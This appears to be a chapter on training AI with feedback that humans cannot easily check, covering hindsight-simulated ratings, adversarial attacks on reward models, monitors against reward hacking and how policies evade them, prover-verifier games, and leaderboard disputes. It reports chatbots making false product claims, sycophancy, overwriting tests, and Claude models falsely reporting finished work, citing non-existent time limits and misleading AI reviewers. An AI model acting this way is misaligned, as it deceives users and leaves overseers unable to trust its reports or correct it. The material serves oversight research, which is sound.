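Critics can help with faults that are visible in an answer, but some faults appear only when a person acts on it. The customer in the simulated shop could not check the chatbot's claim of 8K resolution until the screen arrived. Liang and colleagues therefore propose asking for the rating after the judge knows what followed, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

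Advice is useful if it leads to a decision that turns out well. At the end of the chat, the customer can only predict how the decision will turn out, and the chatbot's words shape that prediction. Training on immediate ratings can therefore raise those ratings by improving the advice or by making the customer more optimistic.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

The formal version starts with the user's utility, which adds up everything the user gains or loses over $N$ steps after the conversation ends at time $k$:

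$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t;\theta)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is what the user does, and $\theta$ stands for the user's preferences. The number $\gamma$ is below 1, so later gains count for less. Write $\bar U(s,z)$ for the average utility when the world is in state $s$ and the user leaves the conversation in state of mind $z$. Then

$$\text{foresight value}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[\bar U(s,z)\big],\qquad \text{hindsight value}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W(\cdot\mid z_W)}\big[\bar U(s,z)\big]$$

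Foresight value is how well the user expects things to go, given the beliefs $b$ they hold after the conversation. Hindsight value is how well things go for the same user according to a world model, a separate model that predicts outcomes from its own information $z_W$. The user's state of mind affects foresight value through both what the user does and what they believe about the products, but it affects hindsight value only through what the user does.

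The method has four steps:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as which product to buy.
2. The world model simulates the outcome of that decision. Developers can leave the conversation out of its prompt, so that the chatbot's claims cannot influence the simulated outcome.
3. A judge who knows both the conversation and the outcome rates the service or compares it with another chatbot's.
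4. Developers train the chatbot on these verdicts in the usual way.

In an earlier workshop paper, Liang and colleagues argued for delaying the feedback. Simulation avoids that wait and doesn't expose real people to the results of bad advice.

### What an inaccurate simulation rewards

Suppose option A lacks 8K resolution. A suitable screen is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot claims A has 8K, the customer is 95% sure of it and buys A. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer leaves without buying anything. The hindsight columns differ in the probability the simulator assigns to A having 8K.

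| Invented example | Foresight value | Hindsight value, simulator at 10% | Hindsight value, simulator at 40% | Hindsight value, simulator at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, customer buys A | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Truth, customer leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false claim scores higher when judged by foresight. With a simulator, it scores lower, even if the simulator is badly wrong and gives A a 40% chance. Embellishing the claim would not raise its score, because the customer has already decided to buy A and the simulator's input does not include the conversation.

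In the version published in July 2026, Liang and colleagues argue that their theoretical result holds even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model, because the chatbot's replies cannot affect the world model's errors and so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort them. They are right about exaggeration, but the last column shows a remaining problem. If the simulator gives A more than a 50% chance, buying A looks better than leaving, so training rewards whatever gets the customer to buy, including a false claim. If the simulator consistently overrates one kind of product, the chatbot can learn to push that kind.

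### The experiments with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues built three settings: the shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each scenario the user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features, such as the source of a restaurant's ingredients or whether a course led to a certificate. Only the chatbot could see the features, and the data sometimes left one unspecified.

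Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B served as the chatbot. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user, who talked to the chatbots of two competing services, made a decision and picked the better service. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 test scenarios.

The researchers compared immediate feedback with two kinds of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the judge learned only part of the outcome, such as whether the purchased product met the requirement. With oracle hindsight, the judge learned the full outcome.

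The first version of the paper describes this information as the true outcome. The later version describes it as a simulation by a world model, Llama-3.1-70B, and adds runs in which the chatbot's own smaller model simulates the outcome. In both versions, a table of product data determines whether the purchase was good. The experiments are therefore better evidence about judges who know the outcome than about simulators that have to predict it.

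The utility measure compares what the user paid with the cheapest suitable option. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution at the lowest price. Option A had 8K and cost \$1,860, option C had 8K and cost \$1,438, and option B cost \$1,010 with its resolution unspecified. The possible scores were:

- buying C: 1,438 / 1,438 = 1;
- buying A: 1,438 / 1,860 ≈ 0.77;
- buying nothing: 0;
- buying B, if it turns out to lack 8K: −1.

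The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended C.

The next table gives the averages for Llama-2-7B in the shop. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and DPO trains directly on the comparisons. Liang and colleagues converted the satisfaction ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

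| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A satisfaction score of 0.97 is almost five out of five. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that lacked what they needed, because only such purchases score below zero and none scores below −1. Hindsight training raised average utility to about 0.2 but made satisfaction much lower, as one would expect if the chatbot now tells some customers that nothing suits them. Customers whom no product suits cannot score above 0, which limits how high the average utility can be.

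The restaurant and course settings, with Llama-3-8B, showed the same pattern. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility substantially.

Training in the shop also affected answers on other subjects. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the team used a version with one true and one false option per question. Models scored higher than the original models after training with partial hindsight, and lower after training on immediate feedback. Hindsight training also did better on two other benchmarks, which covered invented facts, sycophancy and privacy. These results are only modest evidence that honest advice carries over to other subjects, because picking the true option on a test is easier than volunteering bad news to a customer.

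### How immediate feedback changed the chatbot's claims

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later examined the chatbots trained on immediate feedback more closely. They took the cheapest product in each shop scenario, varied what the chatbot knew about the feature the customer wanted, and counted how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it.

| What the product data showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
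|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the data did not specify the feature, the chatbot said so in 62.3% of cases before training and 9.7% after. The researchers also estimated what the model took to be true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had mainly weakened the link between the facts and the model's claims, rather than confusing the model about the facts. More product data would not have fixed the problem, since the chatbot made false claims even when the data contradicted them.

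### Ratings from real people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two chatbots. Both were Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Each of the ten scenarios had ten people per chatbot. Participants could ask about the feature they needed or the price, then bought something or left, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The team counted a return as regret.

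| Chatbot's training | First rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The ratings given at the end of the chat were practically the same, so a company comparing the two chatbots by those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The later ratings differed by more than a point. Across the ten scenarios, the rate of false information was 80% for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and zero for the other.

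The team generated the chatbots' replies in advance, so the 200 people judged replies to only ten shopping problems. The paper's very small p-values (4 × 10⁻⁸ for the second ratings) therefore make the result look more likely to hold for other purchases than it is.

In the first ratings, false claims gained the chatbot trained on immediate feedback only 0.05 points, a difference indistinguishable from chance in groups of 100. If real customers reward false claims so little, training on their individual ratings might produce fewer such claims than training on the simulated customer's verdicts did.

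Direct comparisons may create a stronger incentive, because a customer told that one shop has the right screen and another does not will probably prefer the first. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten such pairs, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer every time. But the true agreement rate could still be as low as about 70% with only ten pairs, and the majority verdict doesn't show how many of the 30 people disagreed.

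### What the buyer never learns

In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot trained with partial hindsight still made a false claim. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but could not see the prices. Options A and B both had adjustable racks, but A cost \$950 and B cost \$770. The chatbot said that only A met the requirement, so the customer bought A, for a utility of 770 / 950 ≈ 0.81.

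Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the reply was also false. A judge who learns only that the dishwasher has adjustable racks will be satisfied. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the cheaper option, but real customers usually learn about the product they bought and not the ones they passed over, so they too see only part of what happened.

People in the human study who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that nothing suits them and they buy nothing, they have no way to discover the mistake. Real hindsight therefore corrects false promises more readily than excessive caution.

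Theorists call this one-sided feedback, or "apple tasting", because only someone who bites into an apple finds out whether it is good. In *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a version in which a chatbot must decide which facts about a user to store. It may later find out whether a stored fact was useful, but it gets no feedback on facts it discarded. Their method learns from existing data first and then adapts to each user. They prove a limit on its total losses, but only if the delay before feedback is at most on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of decisions. For 10,000 decisions, that is roughly 100, up to a constant factor.

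### Slow consequences and mixed causes

An unsuitable television disappoints within days, but advice about a career or a pension may take years to prove good or bad. Liang and colleagues prove that judging two policies after $N$ steps misstates the difference in their full utility by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible gains in one step. As a share of the whole range that utility could cover, this is $\gamma^{N+1}$. With weekly steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, about 59% of the range is still open after a year and 7% after five years. Users who care more about the distant future would have to wait longer still. Simulation removes the wait, but developers cannot check a five-year forecast until five years have passed.

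Late outcomes also have many causes. Suppose good investment advice makes money 60% of the time and poor advice 50%. When the two have different outcomes, the poor advice looks better 40% of the time. This luck averages out over many cases, whereas the boost a false promise gives to immediate ratings does not. However, reliably detecting a ten-point difference takes nearly 400 outcomes for each kind of advice. A real user also acts on only one answer, so real outcomes do not provide the direct comparison between two answers that preference training usually needs, though a simulation can provide it by following both.

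Some consequences never enter the records. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) gives examples from running a business. If a buyer lets the shelves run empty, the sales log does not record the customers who left without buying. If a delivery falls short, the customer may cut orders, but only weeks later. An AI system learning from the log could conclude that its stock levels were fine.

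Advertising and recommendation companies already deal with delayed outcomes, because people may buy something long after they click on an advertisement. *DMRL* (2026) describes methods for correcting data in which a purchase that has not happened yet looks like a failure. Other methods, including the one *DMRL* proposes, predict long-term results from early signals. A chatbot trained on such a signal could learn to exploit it. For example, if customers who do not complain in the first week usually stay satisfied, rewarding the absence of early complaints could favour replies that discourage people from complaining.

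Liang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, companies trained shopping assistants such as Amazon's Rufus on ratings of the conversation alone.

A quicker option is to learn from how users react once they have seen the result. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model first filters out reactions that are not clear verdicts on the result, such as silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort, and then scores the rest at 0, 20, 80 or 100. This should keep politeness out of the training data. But the method can accept a clear verdict that is wrong from a customer who still believes that the screen has 8K resolution, and it misses disappointed customers who never come back.

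### Influence over the later verdict

A capable model might also learn to influence ratings given after the outcome is known. A chatbot that sells a 4K screen as 8K could add that the difference is invisible on ordinary films, so that a customer who sees no improvement suspects nothing. It could also steer people towards choices whose drawbacks are slow to appear, or persuade them that resolution hardly matters.

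The method does not rule this out, because only the world model works without the conversation. The judge still has the conversation in mind when rating the outcome. Liang and colleagues' theory avoids the problem by assuming that people can accurately judge what they have gained so far and that their preferences are fixed. The experiments used small chatbots, so they offer little evidence about what a more persuasive model would learn.

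A model's persuasive influence may fade over time. In the 2026 experiment that set models against elite debaters, most of the models' persuasive effect had disappeared when participants answered again five to ten months later. But a chatbot that someone consults every day can keep renewing its influence.

Developers could compare hindsight ratings with true utility on tasks with known outcomes. If the ratings keep rising but utility does not, the model is probably learning to influence the judge. Developers could also show the outcome to a judge who has not read the conversation. The chatbot would have no chance to prepare that judge for disappointment, but the judge could not tell whether the explanation was clear or the advice was merely lucky.

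## What do adversarial training and testing add?

A judge can look reliable until a policy is optimised against its verdicts. Adversarial methods expose the judge's errors earlier. Usually another model, but sometimes a person, deliberately searches for bad answers that the judge scores highly, and developers use them to test or retrain the judge. The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT did this by hand on a small scale.

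Ordinary accuracy tests miss these answers because such answers are rare among those that people normally compare. Suppose one answer in every thousand is absurd but gets the reward model's highest score. A test set of 2,000 pairs would contain about four of them, enough to lower measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if a policy writes 1,000 answers and the one with the highest score is chosen, there is a 63% chance that the chosen answer is absurd.

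### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to do the searching. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models: the target $R_1$ and a second one, $R_2$, for comparison. The searching model's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

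Here $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt, and $C$ is large enough that an answer below this threshold always receives a lower reward than one above it. The team put both reward models on a common scale and tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12. With $\lambda = 10$, an excellent answer that scores 2 with both models receives 2 − 20 = −18. Gibberish that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the other model receives 1 + 20 = 21, so the search moves towards gibberish.

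Disagreement between reward models does not always mean an answer is bad. In a simulation with a gold reward model, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05) but had a strong negative correlation with it on the searching model's answers (−0.70). The team therefore kept only answers with unusually large disagreement.

Four human annotators also judged 50 pairs of answers per method, without knowing which method had produced each answer. An attack counted as a success if the reward model preferred the answer that the annotators thought worse. The success rate was 100% against a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% against an Nvidia model with 70 billion and 79% against another with 340 billion. Yet all three were among the top performers on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test. Training a policy far past its best point, without a special search,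 succeeded only 18 to 24% of the time.

Each reward model had its own weakness. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

Retraining needs no new human labels. For each prompt, the developers pair the bad answer with an ordinary one that scored above average, and mark the ordinary one as preferred. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the bad answers were too similar.

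Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. In the simulation, their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that developers no longer need to stop training at exactly the right moment. The reward model's score on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, which illustrates that ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to optimisation. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. A method that needs less computing, which adds pairs built from answers to other prompts, was also a strong alternative.

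As in an ensemble, the two reward models can make the same mistake. If both overrate a flattering answer, the searching model gets a low reward for finding it, because its reward subtracts ten times the second model's score. Adv-RM therefore mostly addresses the gap between training reward and approval.

### Reducing the reward for suspicious answers

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, keep the reward model as it is and train a detector to watch over it. A language model called the Hacker looks for high-scoring answers. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal representation of an answer and estimates the probability $A$ that the answer is genuinely good. Apart from the usual penalty for drift, the Hacker's reward is

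$$R(x,y)+\lambda\log A(x,y)$$

The second term is close to zero when the Auditor rates the answer as trustworthy and strongly negative when it does not. The Hacker therefore has to find answers that the reward model scores highly and the Auditor does not flag, while the Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's latest attempts.

A high score alone does not make one of these attempts bad, so the researchers compare it with two answers to the same prompt that people have already ranked. They calculate

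$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

$G$ measures how much higher the Hacker's answer scores than the one people preferred. $C$ measures whether, inside the reward model, the Hacker's answer and the preferred answer differ from the rejected one in the same direction. An answer with a high $S$ has gained its score by differing from the rejected one in some other direction, and the Auditor trains on it as an example of exploitation. The Auditor's examples of good answers are the ones people preferred, after they have been checked against a separate measure for each task.

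The developers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy with the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

On a test of high-scoring answers, genuine ones had an average reward of 0.91 and exploitative ones 0.89, so the reward model could not separate them. The Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with the genuine averages would keep a reward of 0.72, while one with the exploitative averages would fall to 0.04. (The formula needs positive rewards, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.)

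The team ran separate experiments on flattery, padding and programs that game their tests. The results here are for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy test measures whether a model abandons correct answers when the user disagrees.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Gamed programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
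| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

Auditing removed most of the sycophancy that ordinary RLHF had added and kept nearly all of its gain in helpfulness. The comparison with the retrained reward model is the most informative, because both methods use the Hacker's answers. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between them to the Auditor's checks throughout training, whereas a policy can eventually learn to exploit a reward model that developers have repaired only once.

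Exploits also spread between tasks. Training a Hacker only to game programming tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Auditors trained on flattery or padding were each fairly good at detecting the other exploit, but neither did much better than chance on gamed programs. A developer would probably need to train an Auditor on examples of each broad kind of exploit.

Beigi and colleagues say that faults in the preference data may need other remedies. If people preferred a flattering answer, the Auditor would learn to treat it as genuine unless the separate check removed it. That check is easy when a question has a known answer and much harder for personal advice.

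### Judges that flag gaming during training

A policy might learn to get past a fixed detector such as the frozen Auditor. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B, a small model, on three tasks with known loopholes. In programming, the model could overwrite the tests. In medical chat, it earned full marks for agreeing with a physician and half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, a scoring rule that imitates a judge who likes agreement. In short biographies, it could raise its score by inventing details.

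They used two kinds of detector: a probe that reads the policy's internal activations, and a larger language model that judges the policy's answers. They also compared three ways of using a detector's output. A fixed penalty applies to every flagged answer, a graded penalty grows with the detector's score, and screening drops flagged answers from training.

Most programming runs with a simple fixed penalty still ended in gaming. A policy can avoid the penalty by no longer committing the fault or by committing it in ways the detector misses, and training rewards both. The number of warnings can therefore fall while the fault remains.

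A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that made errors at random. Even one that was right only 70% of the time did at least as well as real detectors with equal or higher accuracy, because random errors give the policy no pattern to exploit. With a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, they estimate that gaming earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Four language models used as judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones generally held up better during training.

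Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the gaming. Heavy penalties suppressed it better but made evading the detector more rewarding, and with the heaviest graded penalty, 40% of runs ended with the policy giving hardly any correct answers. Screening stopped the policy from changing its activations to evade the probe, though the policy could still exploit mistakes the probe had made from the start. Gaming was also less common on easier problems, because honest attempts earned more. Without any detector, all runs on the hard programming problems ended in gaming, compared with 60% on the easy ones.

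The researchers then applied these lessons together, using more sensitive detectors, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or screening with a probe. In medical chat, this cut sycophantic answers by about 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge. In the biographies, the improved judge reduced gaming by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9.

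Wong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no method fully removed gaming without affecting performance, and that detectors cannot replace careful task design. Their study used one small model and loopholes they already knew about. Unknown loopholes in a production system would be harder to detect and count.

Keeping one judge out of training for a final check is sensible but not enough. When policies trained against one judge made it 43% less accurate, three other judges not used in training also became 30 to 34% less accurate. Some final checks should therefore rely on known answers or careful human review.

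### Training for solutions that people can check

A developer can also train the policy to write answers whose mistakes are easy to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large "prover" writes solutions, and a "verifier" with about a thousandth of its computing power in training scores them. Each round has these steps:

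1. The verifier trains on solutions whose correctness is known, and learns to score right ones above wrong ones.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that do so.
3. The developers add the new solutions, including the convincing wrong ones, to the verifier's training data for the next round.

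Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for that batch. Let $c$ be 1 for a right solution and −1 for a wrong one, and $h$ be 1 for the helpful role and −1 for the sneaky one. The prover's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases} c\,h\,V' & \text{if } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $V' = 0.8$, a right solution gets a reward of 0.8 in the helpful role and −0.8 in the sneaky role, and a wrong solution gets the opposite. A solution that convinces the verifier less than average gets −1 in either role.

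The aim is completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can make the verifier accept a wrong solution. The paper proves that an ideal version of the game leads to both, but real training only approaches them.

To see whether people benefited too, the team gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. After excluding four contractors whose verdicts were no better than chance, the team had almost 16,000 judgements.

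OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) first tested a prover, a model that writes solutions, trained for correct answers alone. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were usually right. People made nearly twice as many errors when checking these highly optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones. So rewarding correctness alone can also weaken human checking, by making solutions hard to follow rather than falsely convincing.

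Over successive rounds of the prover-verifier game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and more of them were right. However, the prover's accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training on correctness alone, which would imply a starting accuracy of about 40%.

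The sneaky prover's mistakes grew subtler, and people detected fewer of them in later rounds. But this result comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have affected it.

The verifier's size relative to the prover also affected the results. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power led to unstable training and poor solutions, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The team suspects that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

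Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only to get correct answers. The translator rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. On their test, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for their own version of the original game. They did not test the translations on people. They suggest that the original game might have done better if the prover could reason privately before writing its solution.

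A translator also has to write up the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of the total in this test. Its training penalises convincing versions of wrong answers, so in the ideal game the verifier would reject them all. In practice, the translator could make some wrong answers tidier and more persuasive than the solver's own versions. Only a test with people could show how often this happens.

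Both methods need problems with known answers, because otherwise developers cannot tell which convincing solutions are wrong, and so cannot separate the helpful role from the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues hope that clear writing learned on such problems will carry over to other subjects, but they tested only one fairly easy set of problems.

### Testing whether a model improved or only looks better

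Developers can also check whether preference training has worked by testing people under a time limit on answers known to be right or wrong. The developer gives the same prompts to the model before and after training, then mixes the answers so that judges can't tell which version wrote them. One group of judges gives quick verdicts under ordinary conditions. Another group, with enough time, sources and tools, establishes whether each answer is right. When OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update, it had many quick reactions from users but no measure of how often people approved wrong answers to compare them with.

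In this invented example, each model answers 500 questions, and quick judges approve 90% of the right answers every time.

| Invented example | Right | Quick approval | False positive rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 70% | 40% | 80 |
| New model A | 72% | 76% | 40% | 56 |
| New model B | 60% | 76% | 55% | 110 |
| New model C | 68% | 76% | 46% | 74 |

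Quick verdicts alone would show the same six-point improvement for all three new models. The slow verdicts show that A became more accurate, B only became more convincing, and C became somewhat more accurate and somewhat more convincing. Whether C is better depends on its use. It leads to fewer wrong approvals in total, but a user who receives a wrong answer is less likely to notice.

With 200 wrong answers from each model, B's rise in false positives is large enough to trust, but C's six-point rise could easily be chance. Testing C's rise reliably would take about 1,000 wrong answers from each model. The developer should also compare the rates on questions that both models got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did.

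The effects of length and style need to be measured separately. Suppose an editor rewrites every answer in the same plain format and at similar length, and new judges read the results. If B's false positive rate falls from 55% to 43%, while the original model's falls from 40% to 39%, the difference between them shrinks from fifteen points to four, so presentation explains most of it. Careful reviewers have to check the rewritten answers again, since editing can remove or add errors. The developer should report results with and without the adjustment.

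Developers can plant faults in answers to see what the judges respond to. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A developer can run a similar test by adding a factual error to one copy of a good answer and clumsy grammar to another. If quick judges prefer the copy with the factual error, training on their verdicts will favour polish. The slow reviewers should get some planted errors too, since they can also miss things.

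Language models are a risky substitute for the slow reviewers. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a paper from ICLR 2025, found that the preferences of model judges did not correlate with concrete measures of alignment. A policy that has learned to impress one model may also impress another, as Wong and colleagues showed in their programming experiments.

### Style-adjusted leaderboards and the Llama 4 dispute

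Public leaderboards have the same problem on a large scale. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' quick votes, and some of those votes reward presentation. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that started the site, adjusted the ranking for answer length and markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type), and the order of the models changed.

The adjustment adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula. In outline, with $s$ for a model's adjusted strength and $z$ for the length and formatting of its answer,

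$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(s_A-s_B+w\cdot(z_A-z_B)\big)$$

The votes determine the strengths $s$ and the style weights $w$ together. If model A leads by 0.2 points before the adjustment, but 0.3 points come from its longer answers, it trails by 0.1 points afterward.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from LMArena (now called Arena), extended the method to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds, after newer models began to appear more emotionally expressive. Arena warns that the adjustment relies on observed votes and that other differences may remain. If better answers also tend to sound more positive, the adjustment could wrongly attribute votes for quality to style. It also does not check facts, so a short, plain answer that makes a false claim can still win.

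The dispute over Llama 4 was mainly about which model had earned a score. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised a second-place result on Chatbot Arena. The result came from a different, experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. Meta's announcement called this version experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it was a custom model optimised for human preference. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

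Adjusting for style might have reduced the advantage of a chatty tone, but users still would not have known that they would get a different model. Critics of the leaderboard also objected that some companies tested several versions privately and published only selected scores. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a typical error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. A company could avoid this by choosing the version it intends to release and then collecting new votes on it.

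## What happens on work that even experts cannot readily check?

Comparing quick judgments with slow ones works only if the slow ones are reliable. When a research project takes weeks, experts can miss a fault in a quick review, and they may disagree even after a long one. No program can verify the result either. Developers still want models to do such work, and train them with whatever grading they have.

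### Greenblatt's account of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt described his work with two Anthropic models in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The models often stopped before finishing a large task, reported that they had finished, and played down problems. He calls the general tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that a model makes its work look successful, possibly in ways that make it less successful.

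In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to let users interrupt the program at certain points. The model wrote new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model also added no interruption points and ran no tests. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

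The skipped parts were usually the harder ones, where a failure would have shown. Another time, a model ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors. A third model wrote a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but included one of the intermediate answers in each question. It presented a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the fault, then identified it at once when Greenblatt asked if there were any issues.

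Telling the models to be thorough helped only a little. Greenblatt wrote an exit checklist, then added a program that kept the model working until it declared the list complete. Sometimes the model declared this falsely. It also justified stopping early by citing time limits that did not exist.

Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete. Greenblatt thinks this is mostly because it can take in a million tokens at once instead of 200,000, since this problem tends to start late in a long session. But he saw more outright cheating from Opus 4.6, in well over half of attempts on some kinds of task. He began giving models harder tasks at about the same time, so the two models' rates are not comparable.

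This is one researcher's experience, and his tasks were unusual. Many were near the limit of what the models could do, and he often left groups of agents (models that take actions by themselves) to run unsupervised for long periods. He expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming where a person is closely involved. He saw no sign of deliberate sabotage.

### AI reviewers of AI work

One precaution is to have a second copy of the model review the work. Greenblatt found that these reviews were reasonably accurate in simple cases. In harder ones, the report that came with the work often misled the reviewer, sometimes even when he had told it to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when nobody had told them to look for it. When the working model set up its own reviewer, the instructions it gave sometimes made the review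 more lenient.

In one project, several agents tried different ways to raise a numerical score, and one of them cheated blatantly. Greenblatt had another model merge the approaches and describe how they differed. The model's summary contained enough detail for a careful reader to spot the cheating, but the model did not flag it, so he wasted time tuning a combined approach that included the cheat. The model acknowledged the cheating as soon as he asked.

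Keeping the best-looking of several attempts can make this worse, because attempts that involve cheating achieve less but look better. Suppose the model cheats in 10% of attempts, and any attempt where the reviewer misses the cheating looks better than all the honest ones. The table gives the chance that the selected attempt involved cheating.

| Attempts (invented example) | Reviewer misses half of cheats | Reviewer misses one cheat in ten |
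|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 8 | 34% | 8% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |

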